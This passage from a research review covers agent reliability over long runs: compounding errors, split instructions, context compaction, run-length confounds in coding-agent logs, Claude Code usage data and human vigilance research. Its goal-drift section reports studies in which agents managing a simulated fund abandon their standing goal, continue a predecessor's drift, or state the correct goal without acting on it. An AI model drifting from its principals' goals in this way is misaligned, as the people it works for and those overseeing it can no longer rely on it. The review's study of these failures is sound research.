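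The task requires no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half its runs still free of errors by turn 15, which means an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. The errors came from doing both while keeping the total up to date.

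Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers so that the history contained either no mistakes or some. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 with no mistakes in the history, the length must be responsible. The mistakes are responsible for any further drop when some past answers are wrong, because the history is just as long.

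Both effects appeared in the smaller models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. For these larger models, the risk of a first error seems to stay low for 100 turns, but the risk of further errors rises once the first has occurred. Catching that first error would then be much more useful than catching a later one.

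Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every past answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Telling models to recheck their total on every turn worked less well. It helped Gemma models early on, but the checks filled the context window sooner.

The researchers also looked for the same pattern in published records of failed agent runs. They judged that a similar pattern appeared in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in a shopping task and 20% in a set of general assistant tasks. These are rough estimates, because whether one bad step led to the next is often a matter of opinion.

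### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

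Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction was split over several messages than when the model received it all at once. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as the others. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop.

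Laban and Hayashi use ten conversations for each instruction and divide the loss into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, or roughly how well the model does in its best conversations. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th percentile and the 10th. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that most of the loss comes from models becoming less consistent rather than less able.

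That conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. On four of the six kinds of task, each conversation either passes or fails, and the 90th percentile of ten such scores stays at 100 as long as at least two pass. A model could therefore drop from ten passes to two with no measured loss of aptitude, while its unreliability rose from 0 to 100. The small fall in aptitude means that models could usually still succeed some of the time, which makes a fresh attempt worthwhile but helps little when only one attempt is possible.

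The division between lost aptitude and increased unreliability also varies with the setting. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same measures to ten newer models. Aptitude fell and unreliability stayed the same when the models answered from memory, but when they could draw on retrieved documents, aptitude held up and unreliability rose sharply.

Repeating the user's earlier messages helped only partly. The table shows average scores on four kinds of task.

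| Model | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | One per turn, repeated at the end | One per turn, repeated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

When the user repeated everything at the end, the last message GPT-4o received contained the same information as the single list. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the list, so the earlier conversation itself hurt its performance. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early and then build on that answer.

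Adding turns beyond the second made little difference. In a smaller test that split instructions into two to eight pieces, most of the drop in performance for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini appeared with just two pieces. Neither compounding errors nor diluted attention would cause most of the loss that early.

In other conversations, performance declines in different ways. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored answers to real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-4o's average fell from 58.2 on the first answer to 50.2 on the second, then leveled off. GPT-5's average fell further, from 75.2 to 59.0, then roughly leveled off. A Llama model's average fell with every answer, to 38.8 on the sixth. Only 40 of the 238 conversations lasted that long, though, and those may have been harder from the start.

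Losses can also build up. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), users added requirements to a program over eight turns. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks lost some behavior that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. A developer can detect these losses by rerunning the old tests after every change.

A model's score on complete instructions doesn't show how much worse it will do when the instructions arrive in pieces. All five models tested in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) got worse, but those that scored highest on complete instructions didn't always drop the least. The drop varied more between models on code and maths than on describing data.

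### Standing instructions and goals

Developers usually put lasting instructions in a system prompt, a text at the start of the context. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how long models follow such instructions. They gave two copies of a chatbot each its own system prompt, such as one requiring replies in French, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To test a chatbot at each round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question and used a program to score the reply. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went on and began to follow its partner's.

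They also measured how much attention one head of a smaller Llama 2 model gave the system prompt. That attention dropped sharply between turns but barely changed while the model was writing a reply. If attention spread evenly over the text, the prompt's share would fall smoothly with every new token. In this head, the number of turns predicted the drop better than the number of tokens did, though the measurement covered only 12 conversations.

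Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, found no decline over much longer conversations. They gave models 12 facts and rules, then sent 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text on every turn. GPT-4o still had all 12 correct after 142 turns, when the test stopped, and a DeepSeek model had all 12 correct after 200.

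However, the setup made this fairly easy, because the models regularly summarized the conversation and restated the facts, so a recent copy was always near the end of the context. The DeepSeek conversation contained at least 100,000 tokens of irrelevant text, and Ma and Liu only assumed that the whole conversation fit in the model's context window. If the original messages had dropped out, the summaries would still have preserved the facts. The result still shows that a model can remember simple facts through 200 turns of noise, especially if it keeps repeating them.

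Models' drift from their intended behavior can also level off, as *Drift No More?* (2025) found in rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations. Reminding the models of the goal made the drift level off at a lower amount. This resembles the compounding model with recovery, but a stable amount of drift may still be too much for the task.

A goal can be harder to keep than an instruction about style, because a run may include reasons to abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Their lasting goal was to minimize carbon emissions, but they first had to maximize profits for a set period. The longer that period, the worse most agents were at returning to the emissions goal. They more often failed by keeping polluting stocks they already owned than by buying new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no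 drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some of which began with more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking.

Newer models drift less from their goals, but some still drift when they take over from a model that has already drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulated fund, with profit as the goal and messages urging the agent to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and non-reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably corrected it.

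Some of the others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it, so asking an agent to state its goal wouldn't catch this failure. A step limit wouldn't catch it either, because the same model could be safe at step 31 after one history and unsafe at the same step after another.

### Steps, tokens and content

Arike and colleagues also tested whether the distance between the original goal and the current step causes drift. They replaced the profit-seeking period with one equally long message that repeated a single token. In nearly every case the agents drifted far less than they did after the real period, which is evidence that a record of contrary actions does more harm than an equal length of filler. When they replaced the agents' own past replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This second result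 is only suggestive, because an agent that copies the random strings can't trade and so gets the maximum drift score.

Filler can cause errors, however. Serval had Qwen3-8B number the records consecutively in a 400-step bookkeeping task. It made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps, although the context grew throughout each run. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, the numbering failed in all 20 runs, and on one of the two computers used, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had the wrong number. The inserted text didn't stay in the history, so it made the input only about 14% longer at step 100. A shorter insert that listed the codes of earlier records damaged the numbering even more.

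Once the number was wrong, it usually stayed wrong. Serval added 10 to the number partway through 20 runs, and the model carried the error forward every time. When each later message began with the correct number, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. Keeping a small, exact record of the current state outside the model can therefore prevent an error from spreading.

These experiments suggest that the number of steps is the better predictor to monitor when each step changes something that later steps rely on and mistakes are hard to undo. Among the three tasks in which Mittal supplied the operations, success fell fastest on string editing, where one bad edit spoils everything after it. For the strongest models, it fell slowest on the task that only required following one variable.

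The number of tokens should matter more when the agent needs something it read long ago. In the second half of Serval's runs, the model failed to recognize 4% of repeated records when the first copy was 5 or 40 steps back, but 25% when it was 150 steps back. Even here, the failure rate didn't rise steadily with distance, since it was 10% at 300 steps.

In a run without compaction, the token count and step count rise together, so a limit on one works much like a limit on the other. Compaction lowers the token count but not the step count, and its summary may repeat an earlier mistake. A low token count after compaction is therefore weak evidence that the run is going well.

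## Records of real agent runs

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose how much text or how many steps an agent would face. In records of ordinary runs, length depends on the task, the agent and the person watching. Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, so long runs would fail more often than short ones even if length did no harm.

### The same runs compared in two ways

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and many teams publish their agents' runs on it. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared failed and successful runs of three coding agents and found that the failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average. It did not adjust for bug difficulty.

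*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) repeated the comparison with 9,374 runs by 19 agents. Each agent paired a model with a framework, the software that runs the model. For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than the same agent's successful ones. The gap ranged from 14.0% for GPT-5 in the OpenHands framework to 111.9% for a small open model in SWE-agent. But all 19 agents also took more steps on the bugs that fewer agents could fix.

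Nearly every agent had attempted every bug, so Mehtiyev and Assunção could also compare different agents on the same bug. On the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others didn't, the relation between run length and success reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 bugs.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. A strong agent and a weak one each attempt an easy task and a hard task ten times. Each agent's runs on a given task are all the same length, whether they succeed or fail, so length has no effect on success.

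| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 30 steps, 9 of 10 succeed | 60 steps, 5 of 10 succeed |
| Weak agent | 20 steps, 5 of 10 succeed | 50 steps, 1 of 10 succeeds |

The strong agent's failed runs average 55 steps and its successful runs 41, because most of its failures are on the hard task. The weak agent's failed runs are also longer, averaging 39 steps compared with 25 for its successful runs. But when both agents' runs are grouped by task, the successful runs are longer. On the easy task, successful runs average 26 steps and failed runs 22, because most of the successes belong to the strong agent, which takes more steps. On the hard task, successful runs average 58 steps and failed runs 54.

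Some strong agents took more steps partly because they tested their work. Claude Opus 4.5 in the Sonar framework fixed 79% of the bugs and spent 39.3% of its steps on tests and other checks. GPT-4 in SWE-agent fixed 23% and spent 13% of its steps on them. But at least one agent fixed 78% with hardly any testing. So neither the first comparison nor the reversal shows whether working longer helps or hurts.

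Researchers can't easily use a formula to correct for difficulty either, because they have no good measure of it. Twelve of the bugs could be fixed by changing at most ten lines in one file, and human annotators had rated them as quick to fix, yet none of the 19 agents fixed any of them. In all 12 cases the best agent found the right file, but it usually treated the symptom instead of the cause.

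Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using length alone to detect failing runs. They suggest looking at an agent's first ten steps instead, since agents that read more code before their first edit fixed more bugs (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents). However, each agent behaved much the same way on every task. Claude 3 Opus began editing at once on both easy and hard bugs, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waited about nine steps. Early editing may therefore help identify a weak agent but not which of its runs will fail, which is what a company that uses only one agent needs to know.

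### Repeated attempts

To hold the agent and the task fixed, researchers need repeated runs of one agent on the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) assembles collections of such runs. The largest with a single model has 67,074 runs on 6,306 coding tasks. The agent both succeeded and failed at least once on only 27.6% of those tasks. Researchers can't compare failed and successful runs on any of the remaining tasks, so a very large log may contain much less evidence than its size suggests.

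Pooling runs from different tasks can make a predictor of failure look better than it is. In one example from the paper, an agent fixes one bug in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run of the first bug a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk gets an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Its AUROC on the runs of either bug alone is only 0.5, because it gives them all the same risk. A token count could score well on pooled runs for the same reason if harder tasks use more tokens.

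Among runs of the same task, a longer context hasn't always meant a worse result, as *ProgramDistill* found.

### Failure as a cause of length

A run can also be long because it has already failed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 60 failed coding runs. It estimated the chance of success at different points in each run by having an agent continue from each point many times, then used these estimates to locate the step that lost the task. At the median, that step came 27% of the way through the run. Nine runs were lost within the first five steps, but all 60 lasted at least 38 steps, and 44 reached the step limit.

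In runs like these, most of the length comes after the decisive mistake and so can't have caused it. Nine other runs failed only at the last step, when the agent submitted its work or ran out of steps. The researchers chose tasks that the agent solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, so the figures may differ for easier or harder tasks.

A step limit also links length to failure. If runs that reach the limit without submitting an answer count as failures, the longest runs fail by definition. Some of them would probably succeed with a higher limit.

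### Runs that end early

Runs that stop early are missing from the averages for later steps, which can make agents seem to improve or decline when they do neither. Suppose that half of 100 runs make errors on 2% of steps, the other half make errors on 10%, and no run gets better or worse. The average error rate at the start is 6%.

If users lose patience and stop 40 of the struggling runs before step 50, the average error rate over the remaining 60 falls to 3.3%. If instead 40 of the healthy runs finish their work before step 50, the average rises to 8.7%. A chart of error rate against step number would appear to show improvement in the first case and context rot in the second. Real logs contain both kinds of early ending, in proportions that depend on the users and the tasks.

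Even collections made for research can lose many runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) drew on 21 combinations of model and framework, each attempting 240 command-line tasks. Of the 5,040 runs, 1,197 crashed or never finished, and the researchers excluded them because they were studying how agents behave in complete runs. If long runs crash more often than short ones, the remaining runs make long ones look more reliable than they are. Mehtiyev and Assunção's collection lacks only about 1% of the possible runs, some because of timeouts.

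### How long people let Claude Code work

Public benchmarks record what agents do without human supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead analyzed how paying customers and Anthropic staff used its coding agent, Claude Code. It measured turns, each lasting from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then declined somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled or because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suggests that it partly reflects users' growing trust and more ambitious requests.

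Minutes are also an unreliable measure of length because models generate text at different speeds. For example, Anthropic sells a fast mode that makes one model generate text 2.5 times as quickly.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each action and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, but people who disliked the tool probably left before their 750th session, so those who stayed may have been more trusting from the start.

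The length of a turn and the way it ended don't show whether the work was good. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical information (32% of cases). In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. When a user stops a turn after ten minutes, the log has no record of how the work would have gone by the fortieth minute. Users are also more likely to step in when they see trouble, so the turns that reach forty minutes aren't a representative sample of all turns.

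Anthropic reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which tasks were hard and which sessions succeeded. Even if those judgments were all correct, the figures would not show the effect of length, because they compare earlier months with later ones rather than short turns with long ones.

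### Later usage data

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

In these sessions, more actions per message went with a higher success rate. Messages from users whom Claude rated as experts in the task typically led to 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Novices' sessions reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Expertise could explain both the longer chains of actions and the better results, so these figures are not evidence that long chains are safe.

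The success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. Verified success requires a clear sign in the record, such as passing tests or saved code that matches the request. If partial success counts and no such sign is required, the rate for intermediate and expert users rises to 91% or 92%. Anthropic could not observe whether anyone later used the code.

Early endings also varied with the user. Novices abandoned 19% of their sessions that ran into trouble with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for other groups. In a log with many novices, more of the troubled sessions would therefore end early, even if the agent behaved identically for everyone.

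A firmer measure of success requires people to grade the work, which takes much more effort. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research organization Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for an employee.

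### What products do when the context fills

Current products compact the context at different points. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does it automatically near the limit, so a full window doesn't end the session. For developers building their own agents on Claude, Anthropic's *Compaction* lists a default trigger of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. Newer guidance from Anthropic recommends letting the developer's application decide when to compact. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives a default of 90% of the context window, which for a million-token window is 900,000 tokens, six times Anthropic's default.

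A milder method deletes old tool results and keeps the rest. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the method starts at 100,000 tokens by default, keeps the three latest results and replaces each older one with a short placeholder. If the agent can write to memory files, it gets a warning first so it can save what it needs. Deleting results this way changed scores only slightly in LOCA-bench.

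Compaction can reduce the context much more sharply, from nearly 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000 in an example from Anthropic. The company advises against compaction for tasks that need exact values for many variables, and Pai and Xian's MD5 task fits that description. Compaction can also remove standing instructions. Claude Code reloads a project's main instruction file afterward, but Anthropic warns users that it summarizes folder-specific rules along with everything else.

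Repeated summaries can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alternative in its coding agent, Codex. Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out, such as a test result. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. A developer's blog post, *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026), describes an experimental Codex mode that also tells the model how much of its context window is left. In LOCA-bench, this kind of information helped one model and hurt another.

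### Run length without context length

These features make the token count a poor measure of how far a run has gone. Suppose an agent starts with 6,000 tokens of instructions and adds 5,000 at every step. When the context passes 150,000 tokens, the software compacts it to the instructions and a 3,000-token summary. This happens every 29 steps. If the context holds between 105,000 and 110,000 tokens, the agent could be at step 20, 49, 78 or 107. By step 107, its record of the first 29 steps has been summarized three times.

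The saved record may not match what the model saw. When Anthropic's servers delete old tool results, the customer's copy of the conversation stays complete, so a researcher who counted its tokens would overestimate the context length for every later step. The software's own counter can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a case in which the counter shows 334,400 tokens after a web search, although the true context may be only 63,000, because it adds up text that the search tool read in several separate calls. That count would falsely trigger an alarm set at 200,000 tokens.

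Test runs have the same problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, offers several kinds of compaction in its evaluation software. To study length with records like these, researchers need the number of steps, the total text processed, the context length at each step and the time of every compaction. They also need the software version for each run, since a new default can change all later records.

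### Randomizing length in real use

Logs include unclear requests, users who step in and actions with real consequences, which experiments usually lack. In a sample of almost a million actions by customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most mistakes may therefore be repairable if somebody notices them, although a chain of 100 actions would contain about one irreversible action if these were spread evenly. But Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from tests, and it sees each action without the rest of the run.

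More logs of this kind won't be enough to determine whether a long context caused a particular failure, because the users and tasks behind long runs differ from those behind short ones. A company could test the effect of context length by randomly assigning half of its sessions to be compacted at 100,000 tokens and the other half at 200,000, then having people grade a sample of the work from each half. Random assignment would give both halves a similar mix of tasks and users. The company would have to include sessions that users abandoned, or their absence would bias the comparison.

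Such a trial would show which trigger works better, but not why, since earlier compaction both shortens the context and discards information. To separate these effects, researchers could copy a run at one point and continue it several times with the full context, with a summary, and with the summary plus enough filler to restore the original length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's replays already cover the first two conditions.

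## Laboratory studies of human vigilance and workload

Since the 1940s, psychologists have run controlled experiments on people who have to stay alert for long periods. Like agents, people tend to do worse as the work goes on, and there is now a "Fatigue Index" for language models. The human research also matters more directly, because people who supervise agents have to stay alert too.

### Mackworth's clock

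During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines, and they missed more of them as the flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes the simple imitation of the job that Mackworth built. A pointer moved around a blank white surface, one step per second, and the watcher had to report each time it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, so only one movement in 100 was a signal.

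National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detections fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. People who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. In another version, watchers waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their detections rose sharply. Either the interruption or the encouragement could explain the recovery. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, credit the interruption, because Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

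Hundreds of later experiments found the same kind of decline. In most, performance stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15. A straight-line extrapolation from those first 15 minutes to two hours would predict at least four times the actual decline.

### When sensitivity falls

A watcher who reports fewer signals may have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion for reporting one. In 1963 two pairs of researchers measured both. Broadbent and Gregory found only a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity.

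Parasuraman (1979) looked for the conditions that separate the two results. One was the event rate, the number of events per minute that the watcher must judge, whether or not they are signals. The other was memory load. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgment is in front of the watcher. In a successive task, the watcher must compare each event with a standard held in memory.

Parasuraman tested simultaneous and successive tasks with sounds. In the simultaneous task, people listened to bursts of noise and reported any that contained a tone. In the successive task, they heard a repeated tone and reported when it was slightly louder. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, and about one in 15 was a signal at either rate. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms both fell in all four combinations of task and rate, which indicates a stricter criterion for reporting a signal.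 Sensitivity fell only in the successive task at the higher rate.

See and colleagues (1995) then combined 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. They measured the loss as the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of a watch, divided by a measure of the random variation in the scores. They separated sensory signals, such as a brighter light, from cognitive ones, such as a particular digit. The table gives the average loss for each kind of task, as Klein and Feltmate report it, with the number of experimental conditions in brackets.

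| Task and signal | Loss at a low event rate | Loss at a high event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous, cognitive | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive, sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive, cognitive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

The average loss in sensitivity over all 138 conditions was 0.71. (The eight groups in the table contain only 136 and average 0.64.) The largest loss was for simultaneous tasks with sensory signals at a low event rate, though that group has only seven conditions. Under Parasuraman's rule, only successive tasks at a high event rate should show a loss. See and colleagues concluded that watchers lose sensitivity in many more kinds of task than researchers had believed. Event rate still mattered in some of them, such as successive tasks with sensory signals, where the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest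 rates to about 1.0 at the fastest.

The stricter criterion has a simpler explanation. People start a watch expecting more signals than they get, and they report signals less often as they learn how rare they are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supports this account. On this view, part of the decrement is a reasonable adjustment to the evidence, even though it makes people miss more signals.

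### Sensitivity losses that may not be real

Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that many of the reported losses of sensitivity come from how researchers calculate it. In easy tasks, people make almost no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can hardly fall further when they become more cautious. Only the hit rate falls noticeably, so the calculated d′ falls as if sensitivity had declined.

Suppose a watcher has a true d′ of 5 throughout a watch, but a stricter criterion lowers hits from 90% in the first half to 70% in the second. If each half has 500 non-signals, the expected number of false alarms in each is well below one, so the researcher will probably count none. Since d′ can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, a common fix is to enter half a false alarm, which gives a rate of 0.1%. The calculated d′ then drops from 4.4 to 3.6, although the watcher's sensitivity hasn't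 changed.

To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words were lures that named animals without four legs, and these produced more false alarms. The researchers compared responses to the targets and the lures and found that the criterion shifted but sensitivity did not fall. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) disputed both the theory and the method. Klein and Feltmate agree with Fraulini and colleagues that Thomson and colleagues overlooked much of the older literature, which includes studies with longer and harder tasks.

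A more informative method uses signals of many strengths. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, plotted how often people said yes against signal strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they say yes. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Occasional complete lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because people miss even obvious signals. Hit and false alarm rates alone can't separate these causes, because two numbers aren't enough to estimate three or more unknowns.

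In 99 young adults, McCarley and Yamani found all three changes between the first and last parts of the watch, but the loss of sensitivity has found little support in later studies. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people doing a different task, and found a stricter criterion and more lapses but no loss of sensitivity. McCarley and Yamani's participants had to remember a standard, and Román-Caballero and colleagues suggested that this memory might have faded while perception stayed the same. In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) also attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses.

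The strongest test so far is *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026). They had 356 people judge the distance between two small marks on a noisy display, 40 times a minute. They chose the noise and the pace to make a loss of sensitivity likely, yet found decisive evidence against one. They also reanalyzed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with another task.

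Sensitivity may still fall in some tasks, and Klein and Feltmate think that rejecting this explanation entirely goes too far. But these results make lapses and changes in the criterion the better-supported causes. They also weaken the case for using See and colleagues' table as a guide, because few of the studies behind it could have distinguished a lapse from a loss of sensitivity.

### Why people get worse

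According to the resource theory set out by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), watching is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can restore it. Grier and colleagues (2003) cite as evidence the high workload people report after a watch. The theory also fits the finding that practice can prevent the decrement. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider (1981), performance stayed steady throughout the session on a detection task that people had practised over hundreds of trials until it became automatic, but declined on tasks that still required deliberate attention.

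The resource theory has more trouble explaining quick recoveries, because it is hard to see why a telephone call would restore a depleted resource. It also doesn't easily explain two recent sets of experiments, described in *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), in which greater motivation or interest in the task reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance. A defender could reply that motivated people draw on reserves that others hold back, but the theory would then need an independent way to measure those reserves.

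Underload theories hold, by contrast, that watching is too dull to keep anyone's attention, so people become less alert or their thoughts drift. The rise in lapses fits this well, and *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) links drifting thoughts to worse performance as time on the task increases. Causation could run in either direction, since someone who is already doing badly may give up and think about something else. The high workload scores count against the simplest version, in which an undemanding job merely lets people doze.

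Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) tried to combine the two. In their theory, the supply of attention stays the same, but people gradually lose control over it, and more of it goes to their own thoughts. The theory explains why a watch can feel demanding even when the task is easy, because people have to work to keep their minds on it. It also explains the effect of motivation better than the idea that attention runs out.

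The three theories are hard to tell apart by performance alone. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that depletion and failing control both leave less attention for the task, so both predict a loss of sensitivity. If that loss is usually absent, as the 2026 results suggest, that is evidence against both. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues instead favour expectation, which explains the stricter criterion, and mindlessness, which explains the lapses, so there may be no single cause.

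### Measuring workload

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. In the original version, they also go through the 15 possible pairs and choose which of the two contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item is its weight, and

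workload = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

Suppose a watcher rates mental demand at 85, frustration at 70, effort at 65, time pressure at 60, performance at 40 (where higher means worse) and physical demand at 5. With weights of 5, 4, 2, 3, 1 and 0, in that order, the weighted score is 70. A plain average of the same ratings is 54 because it counts the low physical demand as much as the high mental demand, so scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable.

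Several studies in the National Academies Press chapter found workload scores near the top of the scale for watchkeeping, generally higher than for mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning. Scores rose when signals were harder to see or events came faster. The main contributors were mental demand and frustration. The contribution from frustration weakens the scores as evidence for depleted mental resources, since a dull task can be very frustrating without using up much of those resources.

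Too much work and too little can both harm performance. When Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance began to decline with the first signal. But Adams and colleagues found little or no decline over several hours when people watched complex displays with 6 to 36 possible signal sources, although they missed many signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which performance got worse and the decline over time returned. Extra work probably helps by keeping people engaged, until it exceeds what they can process.

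Noise follows a similar pattern. Continuous noise above 90 decibels lowered performance on demanding tasks but not on easy ones, and varied sound at about 64 decibels could improve performance on easy tasks. A safe level of demand therefore depends on what else the person has to cope with.

Measures of workload can also disagree with each other. In one experiment, brief whiffs of peppermint or another scent helped people detect more signals, but participants rated the task just as demanding and felt just as stressed. In another, a supposedly understimulating vigilance task would have seemed restful judging by the number of actions it required, but it raised levels of the stress hormones epinephrine and norepinephrine, as did a busy task with levers and pedals.

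The disagreement makes sense because people can maintain their performance by trying harder. In a simulated workplace, people worked three 12-hour days, each with four one-hour watches between spells of data entry. They reported the most fatigue and strain when they had a successive task and a heavy load of data entry. The researchers suggested that people kept up their standards on the successive task by working harder. A performance measure would then show no problem until they could no longer sustain the extra effort, whereas a questionnaire might show one early. Physiological signs have a different weakness, since stress hormones can rise for reasons unrelated to the task.

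### How far people differ

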